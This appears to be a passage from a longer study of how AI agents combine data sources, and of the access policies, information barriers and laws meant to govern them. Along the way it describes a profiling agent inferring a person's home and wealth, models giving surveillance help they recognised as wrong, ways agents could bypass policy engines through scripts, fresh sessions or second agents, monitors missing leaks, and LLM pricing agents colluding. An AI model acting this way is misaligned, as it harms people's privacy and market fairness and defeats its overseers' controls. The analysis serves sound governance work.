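The owner of a database can refuse a request for data, but an agent can also build a profile of someone from what anyone can find on the web. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Profiling for Pennies*. It starts with a person's name and employer or university, searches for pages, extracts facts from them, and uses those facts to decide what to search for next. As it goes, it updates the person's profile and corrects it when it finds newer or contradictory evidence.

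They first tried the agent on 30 computer scientists who had consented. With three of the stronger models, it found an average of 70, 96 and 101 facts per person, with accuracies of 92%, 93% and 79% respectively. Human experts made no errors but found an average of only 15 facts, so the agent found at least four times as many correct facts with each model. The version that was 93% accurate cost less than three dollars per person but took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than an expert.

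Researchers have unusually large public records, so Chen's group repeated the test with 30 volunteers from a range of backgrounds. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

Most of these numbers reflect thorough searching, since a fact counted even if one page stated it outright. An individual case gives better evidence of compositional inference. The agent followed a link from one volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. Some posts came from cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, others came from a second city at weekends, and others reviewed expensive restaurants in both. From this pattern, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed that all of this was accurate and was shocked, because no single post had revealed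 it.

The case shows how little an agent needs to reach such conclusions. This agent had been told to build a profile, though, so an agent with another task might not do the same. In a survey of 60 people, Chen and colleagues also found that participants considered conclusions drawn from several sources more invasive than facts found by searching or inferred from a single source. Participants disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

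### Proxy variables

The café visits and restaurant reviews were useful because they stood in for something the volunteer had not disclosed. A variable that stands in for one that is missing or barred is called a *proxy variable*. In the university's grade predictions, for example, the high school could let race affect a forecast even though race was not one of the model's inputs.

Sweeney gives the example of a medical table with columns for physician, patient and medication. A list of each physician's patients may not be sensitive, and a list of the medications each physician prescribes may not be either. But a list of which patient takes which medication may well be, because medications usually indicate diseases. If a physician has only one patient, combining the first two lists reveals which medications that patient takes.

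A natural precaution is to delete the sensitive column. Suppose an insurer removes diagnoses from its records but keeps prescriptions. Suppose also that 5% of patients have diabetes, and that 90% of those patients and 1% of everyone else take a particular drug. For a patient who takes the drug,

P(diabetes | drug) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83%.

Deleting the diagnosis column doesn't change this calculation, because the link between the drug and diabetes comes from how doctors prescribe, and the drug column still reflects that. A language-model agent may already associate the drug with diabetes. A model trained only on the remaining columns may never represent diabetes as such, but it can still use the drug to improve its predictions if diabetes affects what it predicts.

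The insurer could delete the drug column too, but then the agent couldn't answer legitimate questions about prescriptions, and other columns might still reveal the diagnosis. Checking each remaining column separately for a link with the disease wouldn't be enough, because two columns can form a proxy together even when neither is one alone, as shift and exit time do in the warehouse.

### What the absence forecast implies

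The warehouse agent's data has no health column that could be deleted, but its forecasts can still imply something about health, because illness is one of the main reasons people miss work. Suppose that three-quarters of absences are due to illness, whether or not there was a mismatch the day before. With the figures used earlier, 30% of workers with a mismatch will be off sick the next day, compared with 3% of the rest. Anyone who saw only the roster or only the badge log would have to assume 5.7% for everybody.

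On a typical day, about 20 of the 200 workers have a mismatch, and about six of those 20 will be off sick the next day. Roughly eleven workers in total will be off sick, so the agent's list of likely absentees would include more than half of them. The other fourteen or so people on the list won't be off sick, so a supervisor who treated it as a list of the unwell would be wrong about most of the people on it.

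This case fails the test that Qiao's group proposed, because a 30% chance doesn't support the conclusion "this worker is ill" with high confidence. But a worker might still want to keep a fivefold increase in the probability of illness from an employer, and a high-confidence threshold excludes it. The warehouse also differs from the benchmark, where the agent with the expense report could do its job well without mentioning a job search. An agent that forecasts absence can't remove every trace of illness from its forecasts without making them less accurate, because illness causes much of the absence it has to predict.

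The agent may not have to name anyone, however. If one replacement is as good as another, the operations manager needs only the expected number of absences. On a typical day, the agent would forecast 180 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.40, or about 15. On a day with 30 mismatches, the forecast would rise to about 19. The manager could call in the right number of people without learning whose exit times had raised the forecast. But the agent would still have worked out a probability for each worker, and anyone with access to its records could look up those probabilities.

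## Why do the objective and the permissions both let the combination through?

Either the warehouse agent's objective or its permissions could in principle have ruled out forecasting from the mismatch between exit times and shifts. Drafting them more carefully in the usual way wouldn't have helped, because a measure of forecast error applies equally to any method, and a list of readable files doesn't restrict whether the agent combines them.

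### An objective ranks results

The agent's score depends only on its forecasts and on who turns up. Two strategies that produce the same forecasts therefore have the same error, even if one compares exit times with shifts and the other reads workers' private messages. If F(π) stands for the forecasts that strategy π produces and S(π) for its score, then

F(π) = F(π′) implies S(π) = S(π′).

The company could change this by adding a penalty to the error whenever the agent uses the badge log. With the figures used earlier, the log lowers the expected error by about 0.012 per forecast, so a penalty of 0.02 would deter the agent and a penalty of 0.01 would not. But if the pattern grew stronger, using the log could lower the expected error by more than 0.02, and the larger penalty would no longer deter the agent either. Besanson (2026), whose *SARC* is a design for checking rules while an agent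 runs, argues more generally that finite penalties are no substitute for hard constraints. The company would also add this penalty only if it had already thought that the agent might misuse the badge log.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such contracts are practically impossible to write because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and some conduct is too hard to observe or to prove to a court. People also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or have a court settle the matter once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that objectives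 for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so gaps in them are routine and largely unavoidable.

An example from earlier work on AI safety illustrates the difference between people and machines. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the vase has no effect on its reward. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around it. She knows that her employer might charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. In effect, law and custom add an *implied term* about vases to her contract.

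Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI systems will also have to draw on norms from outside the objective. They don't think designers can just write those norms in, because the right answer varies too much. The worker should probably break the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but perhaps not if those people regard the vase as sacred. On this view, the system needs a person's ability to work out how a community would judge an action in context. Later work, such as *Reading the Room* (2026), calls this "normative competence".

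*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. It argues that fully specified contracts would probably cost too much to draft and enforce. It cites constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, as one way to supply general rules.

Contract theory also covers who makes the choices that a contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between *formal authority*, the right to make a choice, and *real authority*, the ability to make it in practice. The head of security at the warehouse has formal authority over the badge log. But she doesn't know that anyone could use it to predict absences, so in practice the agent decides whether to use it that way.

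### Models that know the norms

The comparison dates from 2018, when a typical learning agent knew nothing about the world beyond its training task. A current language model has been trained on a vast amount of text, including text about employers, privacy and fragile objects. It would very likely steer around the vase, and if asked, it could explain why workers might object to the use of a building security log to predict their absences. Perhaps the model can now supply the implied terms itself.

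Models don't always follow the norms they can recognise, however. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and found that its internal activations clearly distinguished appropriate from inappropriate disclosures. In role-play, the model still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) asked open-weight models for practical help with harmful projects. In 79% of cases involving surveillance, the model recognised that the project was wrong and gave guidance anyway, compared with 4% of cases involving trafficking. The models were most compliant about workplace surveillance.

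*NormAct* (2026) tests whether agents acting in physical surroundings follow unstated social norms during ordinary tasks, such as using a crosswalk when there is a shorter route. Describing the relevant parts of the scene to Gemini 3 Pro improved its compliance more than giving it general norms. A forecasting agent may similarly know a lot about workplace privacy without connecting it to a column of exit times.

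Better models may close this gap, but even a warehouse agent that understood the norms perfectly couldn't infer the company's decision from them, because the company hadn't made one. The human worker has the same problem in hard cases, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that she and her employer may then need lawyers or a court to resolve the question.

Two qualifications apply. Some norms are so settled that a court would enforce them, and these have much the same effect as a decision by the company. The norm against smashing a client's vase is that settled, but probably no norm about comparing exit times with shifts is. The company could also tell the agent to use any method it judges the company would accept. That would be a real decision, although a risky one, and it would govern the resulting strategies, whereas permission to open two files is a much narrower decision.

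Knowing the norms is still useful because it lets an agent recognise that a method is contentious, for example on privacy grounds, and ask about it.

### Rules that judge one step at a time

Permissions restrict what the agent does instead of scoring its results, but most of them apply to one step at a time. A rule of that kind cannot allow the agent to use either of two files alone and also forbid it from using both together.

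To see why, let g(s) be 1 if the rule allows step s and 0 if it forbids it. The rule allows a sequence of steps when it allows every step in it. Suppose the agent may read A and may read B, so that

g(read A) = 1 and g(read B) = 1.

After the agent reads A, it asks to read B. The function g takes only the proposed step as input, so g(read B) is still 1, and the agent gets both files. The only way to prevent this with g is to set g(read A) or g(read B) to 0, which forbids one of the files altogether.

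A rule that inspects each step more closely could reject, for example, a database query that joins the two tables. The agent could then read the tables in two separate queries and compare them itself. A language-model agent can make that comparison in an ordinary call to the model, which looks the same from outside whatever the model is comparing.

The 40 sources considered earlier form 780 pairs and about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰ − 40 − 1) sets of two or more. An administrator who grants access to all 40 has let the agent use every one of these sets. If the administrator then removes the badge log to prevent one troublesome pair, the agent also loses 38 other pairs and about half of all the sets.

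Organisations have nevertheless relied on single-step rules for decades. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace these rules to models from the 1960s and 1970s, in which each decision concerned one subject, one object and one right, such as whether a given program may read a given file. They argue that these models assumed trusted code would fix the set of requests in advance. The permissions didn't have to govern combinations of requests, because people could find those combinations by reading the code. People can't do this when an agent chooses its own requests.

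Wei and Xiong conclude that the principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access it needs, has to apply to the agent's whole plan. Suppose an agent can write a report either by using approved records on the company's own computers or by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive, because the agent could have written the report without sending the records outside the company.

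Lahjouji and Colaco likewise rate access control as a mature technology that doesn't address compositional leakage. Developers also seem to want rules that depend on earlier steps. *FAVA* (2026) examined public software projects with instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% had rules about the order of steps, such as not committing code before running the tests.

### Policies that depend on the path

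Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take the agent's history into account. Their central concept is the *execution path*, the ordered record of an agent's steps on a task, written P = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to a language model or to a tool such as a database, or a task handed to another agent.

A *policy* is a function that the system evaluates before the agent takes its next step:

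π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, and s\* is the step it proposes. Σ is a *shared state*, a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. The result is supposed to be the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

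Ordinary access control is a special case of this function that doesn't use P or Σ. It returns 0 if the agent may take steps of the proposed type and 1 if it may not. Instructions in a prompt make some paths less likely but don't stop the agent from taking a step, so they are not a case of this function.

A component called the *policy engine* evaluates all the policies and combines their scores:

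v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) ⋯ (1 − πₙ).

If one policy scores a step at 0.2 and another at 0.5, then v = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Depending on v, the engine lets the step proceed, pauses the agent to give it a hint or consult a person, or blocks the step and ends the task.

Kaptein and his co-authors describe v as the probability that the step violates at least one policy, but this is correct only if the violations are independent. The probability would be 0.5 if every step that violated the first policy also violated the second, and 0.7 if no step could violate both. v also rises with the number of policies. Ten policies with a score of 0.1 each give a v of 0.65, which might be enough to stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. The paper lists this as an open problem.

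### A barrier for the warehouse

The scoring problems mostly disappear for policies that return only 0 or 1, since a single score of 1 makes the total 1 whatever the others are. An *information barrier* is a policy of this kind. It prevents anyone who has seen one set of data from using a certain other set. For the warehouse, the company could tag the roster "staffing" and the badge log "security", and then define

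π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = 1 if s\* reads data with one tag and P or Σ shows that A already has data with the other, and 0 otherwise.

On a typical evening, the policy would work as follows.

| Step the agent proposes | Tags already on record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the roster | None | 0 | Proceeds, and the engine records "staffing" |
| Read the badge log | Staffing | 1 | The engine pauses the agent |
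| Issue a forecast from the roster | Staffing | 0 | Proceeds |

The company would want the engine to pause the agent at the second step and tell it to continue without the log. Blocking would end the task, so there would be no forecast that evening. Even with the pause, the agent would go back to giving everyone the same forecast.

The record must also outlast a single task. In the system that Kaptein and colleagues outline, the shared state stores barrier tags for each active task. An agent with a long-term memory could read the badge log during one task, save notes, and compare them with the roster during the next. The tags would therefore have to stay with the agent's memory for as long as the agent kept the notes.

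Using two agents creates the same gap. One could read the log and send a summary to the other, which has read only the roster. Neither agent's path would contain both files, so the policy needs Σ as well as P.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms faced these problems long before AI agents existed. An analyst who has seen an oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor, so firms separate the two sets of information with a barrier called a Chinese wall. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) modelled this barrier mathematically. At the time, the London Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the force of law, and a firm that had implemented them correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

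In the model, all the files about one company form a *company dataset*, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict of interest class*. The computer records which files each user has accessed. It grants access to a new file only if every file the user has already accessed either concerns the same company as the new file or belongs to a different conflict of interest class.

A new analyst can therefore open any company's files first. If she opens those of Oil Company A, she can still open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies don't compete, but she can no longer open Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would have lost access to Oil Company A. Brewer and Nash prove that each user can see at most one dataset in each conflict class, so a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class.

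In Kaptein's terms, the table N is a simple shared state, and the access rule is a policy that returns 0 or 1. Brewer and Nash also show what goes wrong without the table. Bell–LaPadula, the leading military model of the time, compares a person's clearance with a file's classification. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over one of the companies she covers, whether this is safe depends on which files the colleague has already opened, and Bell–LaPadula doesn't record that.

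Their model also addresses both gaps in the warehouse barrier. Brewer and Nash insist that the wall must apply to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open one competitor's files in one program and the other's in a second. The equivalent for an agent would be starting a new session to get a clean record. The model also restricts writing. If one analyst can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read Oil Company B and Bank A, the first could copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, where the second could read them. The model therefore forbids analysts from writing to one company's dataset while they can read another's, unless the information they can read there no longer identifies the company it came from.

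The model doesn't fit every case. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports a major flaw that T. Y. Lin pointed out in the original proof in 1989. It treats conflict as a relation between pairs of datasets. Pairs would suit the warehouse better than classes, because the company might want to keep the badge log apart from both the roster and the record of approved holidays, while letting the agent use the roster and the holidays together. If all three were in one class, the agent could use only one of them.

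### Has anyone shown that path policies work?

Kaptein and his co-authors present no experiments. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose product the paper describes as an example of the approach. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is. They aren't true probabilities, because estimating those would require a large set of agent paths with violations marked by people, which doesn't exist yet. The argument that single-step rules can't control combinations doesn't depend on any of this, but the claim that path policies work well in practice needs evidence from other sources.

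*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on the model Qwen3-30B on a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. Each action was permissible on its own, but without a guard the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the task's purpose made almost no difference, and the agent still exceeded the total in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and didn't interfere with any of 120 harmless runs. This is good evidence that a rule that tracks earlier actions can stop violations that a rule checking one action at a time misses. However, the researchers knew in advance which limit mattered, and an agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded it, even without a guard.

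Besanson's experiment has a similar limitation. In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task with different random seeds, the system never violated its hard constraints when the software recognised violations perfectly. When Besanson added errors to the checks, violations reappeared roughly in proportion to the errors. Software that blocks whatever its rules describe should behave this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a company would write the right rules. Besanson acknowledges that if a rule misses a whole class of harmful actions, the system can still pass its audits, because they check it against the wrong specification.

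Rules that depend on history can also be hard to maintain. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) give an example in *Agenra*, a working language for such rules. An agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. The system checks two permissions in order, the first for deleting B and the second for deleting A. If an administrator broadens the first to cover either file, an agent that deletes A uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, even though the administrator meant only to make the rules more generous. The agent can also delete A a second time, which the original rules did not allow.

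### Who thinks of the pair?

A barrier between the roster and the badge log would have stopped the mismatch strategy, but the company would have had to write it before the agent found the strategy, when nobody had thought of comparing the two. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their software cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, and that the application's developers must supply the labels and rules. An information barrier can therefore enforce a decision about combining sources only after someone has made that decision.

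The company could restrict combinations without ruling on each pair, though. It could tag each of its 40 sources with the department that owns it and forbid combinations across departments unless someone approves them. This requires 40 tags instead of 780 separate rulings, and it would have covered the mismatch strategy. But it would also block many other combinations. If five departments owned eight sources each, 640 of the 780 pairs would cross a boundary, and somebody would have to review the useful ones.

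Even a barrier around a single pair blocks harmless uses. The company might want to compare the same two files to find workers who stayed late and are owed overtime, or to check after a fire alarm whether anyone on shift is still inside. The barrier depends only on which files the agent has read, so it would stop these uses. It would also block every larger set that includes both files, about 275 billion of the 1.1 trillion.

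Information-flow control, which tracks labelled data through the agent's work, could in principle restrict only certain outputs. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can yet tell which of a language model's inputs influenced a given output, so the safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of every input. Before long, everything the agent produces carries every label. If an agent checked the badge log after a fire alarm, its next absence forecast would be labelled "security", even if it used only the roster to make that forecast.

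A barrier also leaves the objective unchanged, so the agent still gains from any substitute for the blocked file. If the company's car park records when each car leaves, an agent barred from the badge log could compare those times with the roster and recover much of the same pattern. Kaptein's group warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. They add that an agent able to run its own code might bypass the policy engine, or do several things inside a script that the engine records as a single step.

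### Reading both files but using them for only one purpose

The company might prefer to let the agent read both files for overtime and fire safety, but not let exit times affect its absence forecasts. This rule would preserve the harmless uses, but checking that the agent follows it is much harder, as Pandey and colleagues show with a scheduling assistant.

The assistant may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers a slot at ten o'clock. In another, the user is free at the same times, but the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers eleven o'clock. Each offer is acceptable on its own, since the user is free at both times. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the assistant's choice depended on the kind of meeting, which it wasn't supposed to use.

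Under the rule, whenever everything the assistant is allowed to use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same. A single run can't violate this rule on its own, so any monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation. Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge the assistant's actions one by one. Eight never flagged an action, and the ninth flagged them about as rarely as it flagged harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the problem in all 30 trials and the other caught it in 17.

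The theorem shows that such violations can escape a monitor, but it doesn't show that agents commonly commit them. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a similar scheduling task and found no leak in 80 runs.

The limit also applies to path policies that examine only one path at a time. The warehouse company could tell from a single evening's path that its agent had read both files and then issued forecasts, but it couldn't be certain whether the exit times had changed them. To find out, it could run the agent again with the exit times shuffled and compare the two sets of forecasts. The company wouldn't need this test if it kept the badge log out of the forecasting task altogether, but it would then need a separate agent, with its own memory, for overtime and fire safety.

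## Which laws treat combining data as a decision of its own?

The warehouse company never decided whether its agent could compare badge times with shifts. A few laws would have required someone to decide before the agent made the comparison. Some of these laws apply when an organisation combines records, others when it uses data for a new purpose or changes a system it has already assessed. Whether a law would cover an unplanned strategy depends largely on which of these events triggers it.

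### Matching records in the US government

The US *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974, is the clearest example of a law that regulates combining data in itself. Under the Act, a federal agency may not disclose a record for use in a matching programme "except pursuant to a written agreement" with the recipient (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreements and Notices*).

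The Act covers computerised comparisons that agencies use to check who is eligible for federal benefits, or to recover payments and debts under benefit programmes. It also covers such comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records with each other or with outside records. The Legal Information Institute's *5 U.S. Code § 552a* excludes matches that produce only aggregate statistics without personal identifiers.

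An agreement for a match must state its legal authority, justification and anticipated results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights*. It must also describe the records and explain how the agencies will protect them, notify people and verify the findings. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must approve the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months before renewal. An agent's unplanned match could hardly meet these conditions, because an agency can't state the anticipated results of a match it didn't plan.

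Suppose an agency asks an agent to reduce benefit overpayments, and the agent begins comparing payment files with another agency's employment records. This would be a matching programme, because the definition doesn't depend on who thought of the comparison. The second agency would have broken the law if it had released its records for that use without an agreement. The legal position is less clear if it had lawfully released them earlier for another reason, because the rule restricts disclosure for matching, not the comparison itself.

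The Act wouldn't cover an ordinary company's warehouse. It might not cover a federal warehouse either, because an agency that compares only its own records is exempt unless it aims to take adverse action against federal employees. A federal warehouse could therefore use the mismatch to forecast absences without an agreement, but it would lose the exemption if it made the comparison to discipline people who leave early.

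### Consent on the largest platforms

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its main platform services with personal data from its other services or from third parties. It also bars the gatekeeper from using the data across services that it provides separately. A gatekeeper may do either if it offers the user a specific choice and the user consents.

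Here the person the data describes decides whether it may be combined. The ban on combining data applies whatever the gatekeeper's reason, so it would apply to an agent that joined someone's searches to their viewing history to predict clicks, even if no engineer had suggested it. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the article over the choice the company had given Facebook and Instagram users.

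A gatekeeper couldn't easily get users' consent in advance for whatever combinations of data its agents might discover, because European law requires consent to be specific and "any useful combination" is too vague.

### Using old data for a new purpose

Most organisations are neither federal agencies nor gatekeepers. In Europe, their use of personal data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the purposes data may be used for rather than the act of combining it. Its principle of *purpose limitation* requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. The UK's version of the GDPR has a similar principle.

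The GDPR's compatibility test therefore applies when an organisation uses data for a new purpose, even if the data comes from a single file. The *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, must then decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless it has people's consent or a law that authorises the new use. An organisation can join two files without applying the test if it collected both for that purpose, although the GDPR's other rules still apply.

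Data-protection authorities have begun to apply these rules to agents. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents, *Tech futures*. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns of almost exactly what happened in the warehouse: future agents may process information in ways their developers didn't anticipate, or reuse information that an organisation collected for a different purpose.

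The ICO says the organisation stays responsible and must work out how to meet its obligations before processing begins. It also warns organisations against getting round the rule by defining the purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do. It adds that they should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful in the future. That advice conflicts with the logic of Good's theorem, under which any free source is worth consulting.

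Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, writes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent that takes over a clerk's work and queries the same systems may involve no new processing. The controller must establish a legal basis for any processing the agent does add, and must inform people before the agent uses existing data for a new purpose. The AEPD lists excessive use of data and inferences about new categories of data among the risks when an organisation fails to control an agent's reasoning.

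### The warehouse under the GDPR

If the warehouse is in the European Union, the GDPR applies, because shifts and exit times describe identifiable workers and comparing them counts as processing. The company is the controller, and it can't pass that responsibility to the agent, because an agent has no legal standing of its own.

The next step is to compare purposes. The company keeps the roster to plan staffing, and forecasting absences to fill shifts is part of that purpose or close to it. It keeps the badge log for building security, so forecasting absences is a new purpose for the log. No law requires the company to use the log this way. Consent would also be a weak basis for doing so, since workers may not feel free to refuse their employer.

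That leaves the compatibility test, for which Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors. How they apply depends on whether the agent gives the operations manager a list of likely absentees or only the expected total.

| Matter to consider | List of likely absentees | Expected total only |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since both concern who is in the building but little else | The same |
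| Context in which the company collected the data | Workers have to badge out and wouldn't expect this use | The same, though fewer workers might object |
| Nature of the data | Exit times are ordinary, but the list hints at who may be ill | The total doesn't, but the agent still works out a probability for each worker |
| Possible consequences | Suspicion or pressure from a supervisor | Few for any one worker |
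| Safeguards | The company can restrict who sees the list | The company can also replace names with codes and delete the individual probabilities each night |

The list would probably fail this test. The total has a reasonable chance of passing, but the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor, so careful lawyers could disagree.

The third row could also trigger stricter rules. The GDPR gives special protection to some kinds of data, including health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveals such information indirectly. It isn't clear whether a 30% chance of being off sick counts as revealing health information. If it does, the company needs one of a short list of additional justifications. The ICO advises organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could infer such data, even when the agent's stated purpose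 is unrelated.

If the new purpose passes the comparison, the company must still tell the workers about it before the new use starts and update its record of how it uses personal data. If the risk to workers is high, it must also carry out a formal impact assessment. It is unclear whether the company needs a new legal basis. Recital 50, an introductory passage in the GDPR, suggests that a compatible use can rely on the original one, whereas the AEPD asks for a legal basis whenever an agent adds processing.

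The warehouse agent was already using the mismatch before anyone could take these steps, so the company would almost certainly have broken its duty to inform the workers, even if the comparison itself was compatible.

The result also determines whether the strategy was ever ungoverned. If the comparison is incompatible, European legislators had already forbidden it, much as Hong Kong law had forbidden the simulated firm's marketing emails. If it is compatible, the company may decide whether to allow it, and the strategy remains ungoverned until the company decides.

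### Changing a system after its assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, including some that use no personal data. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, and that classification depends largely on a system's *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that developed the system.

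A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and again after a *substantial modification*. A substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or modifies its intended purpose. An unplanned strategy fits the first half of this definition well.

It fits the rest less easily, because there has to be "a change to an AI system". Further training that alters a network's weights is arguably such a change. But if a language model unexpectedly compares two files in the middle of a task, the model, tools and permissions are the same as the day before. One could argue that the system has changed because it now does something new, or that it hasn't because it already had the ability. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on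 substantial modification, which could settle the question.

The question has little legal effect yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, several of them in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under certain product-safety laws. A system already in use by the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

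The warehouse agent might not count as high-risk even then. The list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A program that predicts tomorrow's headcount doesn't obviously fit that description, but one that checks each worker's exit time against their shift comes much closer, whatever its documented purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that they cover agents coordinating linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this provision, a regulator could consider what the steps do together, even if each is harmless alone.

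In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan normally needs one.

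For example, the maker of a hip-fracture detector could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan couldn't include a strategy nobody had thought of, so any significant change of that kind would have to go back to the FDA. But the procedure depends on the manufacturer knowing about the change. The detector that Badgeley's group studied had learned its shortcut during original training, so there would have been no later change to report.

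### High prices without an agreement

Competition law is harder to apply because it usually depends on a human decision, which may never have taken place. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition. Rivals don't generally break these rules merely by watching each other's prices and independently deciding not to undercut them, which is known as *tacit collusion*. Software might be able to sustain tacit collusion more easily than people can.

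Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, an old and simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation, sometimes tries another action, and updates the table. Two such programs set prices for competing firms over and over again. If the market has 100 potential buyers and firm i charges pᵢ, then its sales are

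qᵢ = 100 e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

Each unit costs 1 to produce, so the firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. If the firms set prices only once, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3. At this competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn 33.7 from each.

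Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price. If one cut its price to 1.66 for a single period, it would earn 41.2 and its rival's profit would fall to 20.1. But if the rival then charged the competitive price in every later period, the first firm would gain about 7 once and lose about 11 in each period after that. A credible threat of retaliation can therefore keep both prices high.

After learning, the programs typically earned profits 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

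Sceptics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, during which a firm would lose money, and a competitor could exploit them.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) removed the long training period by using the language model GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Before each decision, an agent received its costs, prices and its own sales for up to 100 past periods, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating or retaliating. It wasn't told that its competitor was also a program.

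The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The second stated that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. In the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level under both sets. They were much higher under the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. Yet agents given the first set consistently answered, when asked, that undercutting a rival increases sales. The small difference in emphasis changed the outcome, though neither set would look suspicious to a lawyer.

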